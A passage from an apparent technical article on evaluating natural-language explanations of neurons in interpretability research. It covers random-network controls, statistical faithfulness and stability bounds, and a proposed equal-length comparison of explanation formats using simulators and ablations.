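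For longer formats, the important measure is the gap between the scores for the trained and random networks. If a list raises both scores by 0.1, it probably captures more about words but nothing more about what the model learned. Descriptions of effects may do better on this control, because the tokens that a feature promotes in a fully random network should have nothing in common. But Heap and colleagues tested only descriptions of when features fire.

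### What statistical guarantees cover

An explanation can also look good because someone tried many candidates on a limited set of examples. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large this effect can be for image-model methods that choose the best concept from a fixed set.

They call an explanation faithful if its match with the neuron carries over from the test images to new images of the same kind. This is different from circuit faithfulness and involves no intervention on the model. Suppose the match is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree. With *n* images and |*C*| candidate concepts, the measured share is within *r* of the true one for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

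$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The concept that looks best is then at most 2*r* worse than the actual best concept. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.023.

The formula also shows how *r* grows with the length of an explanation. An explanation of 180 bits is one of 2<sup>180</sup> possible explanations. If a fixed simulator turns each into yes-or-no predictions, *r* rises to 0.08. For a list of five clauses of that length, or 900 bits, *r* is 0.18, and bringing it back to 0.08 would take about 49,000 examples. These values of *r* are upper limits, and actual errors are usually smaller, but they show why a longer explanation needs more evidence.

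The guarantee assumes a finite set of candidates and independent test examples. Neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents provide less evidence than 10,000 separate images. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other kinds of data, where the 2021 explanations of BERT's neurons failed.

Agreement is also a poor measure for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron fires on 3% of inputs, the claim that it never fires is right 97% of the time. Intersection over union avoids this problem, but then only inputs where the neuron fires or the concept appears count towards *n*, and there may be very few of these for rare concepts.

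Yan and colleagues also ask whether a neuron would get the same explanation from different data. They draw 100 new samples from the test images, with replacement, and run the explanation method on each. They add concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. Under further assumptions, they prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept.

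Those assumptions are demanding. The right concept must be among the candidates and match the neuron better than every other candidate by a clear margin. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all use the same images, so an unrepresentative collection would bias every run.

A neuron that responds equally to dogs and violins has no single best concept, so it violates the margin assumption. The method might return both concepts, but that set would mean that one of them is probably right, not that the neuron has both meanings. Readers therefore need to know whether a longer answer expresses uncertainty about one meaning or describes several.

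### Comparing the formats at equal length

A fair comparison would give every format the same number of words, the same evidence and the same explainer. The invented explanations below are each 13 words long and describe a single neuron.

| Format | Explanation | A test that could favour it |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | Names of French cities and regions, mostly in travel guides and hotel reviews | New travel writing |
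| List | Names of French cities; names of soft cheeses; closing brackets in computer code | Recipes and programs |
| Conditional rule | Names of French cities, but only if the text hasn't mentioned France yet | Texts that mention France before Lyon |
| Circuit description | Driven by features for French cities; makes "France" and "French" more likely next | Setting the neuron to zero after "Lyon is a city in" |

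At a fixed length, each format has to leave something out. The list omits the neuron's effect, and the circuit description omits cheese. Any single test would favour the formats that include what it measures, so the comparison needs all of the tests. Running it at both 13 and 60 words would show whether a format scores better because of its structure or only because it is usually longer.

A simulator should receive each full explanation and predict the neuron's activations on text from a collection that the explainer never saw. Researchers should also include examples written to expose mistakes, such as a text that mentions France early on. Whatever the explanation's format, the simulator should receive only the explanation and the text, because a circuit description would have an unfair advantage if it came with the activations of other units.

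Given a prompt and the explanation, the simulator should also predict which next tokens become more or less likely when researchers silence the neuron or double its activation. The researchers would need several kinds of ablation, because replacing activations with zeros can misrank circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, which would be a harder test of any claim that the rest of the model doesn't matter.

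The controls would be explanations from other neurons, known functions and random networks. Scoring the text by how well activation vectors can be rebuilt from it would be unsuitable, because natural language autoencoders can rebuild them well from text whose statements are mostly implausible.

Some published comparisons cover parts of this design. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran both an input test and an output test on the same units, but they didn't hold length constant or include lists, conditional rules or circuits. ROTATE's comparison with Transluce's labels used only excerpts on which the neuron fired. Circuit descriptions were hard to include until recently. In November 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still considered it an open problem to write them automatically for arbitrary circuits. ADAG can now write them for groups of neurons on narrow sets of prompts, so a first comparison could use questions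 about capitals or simple sums.
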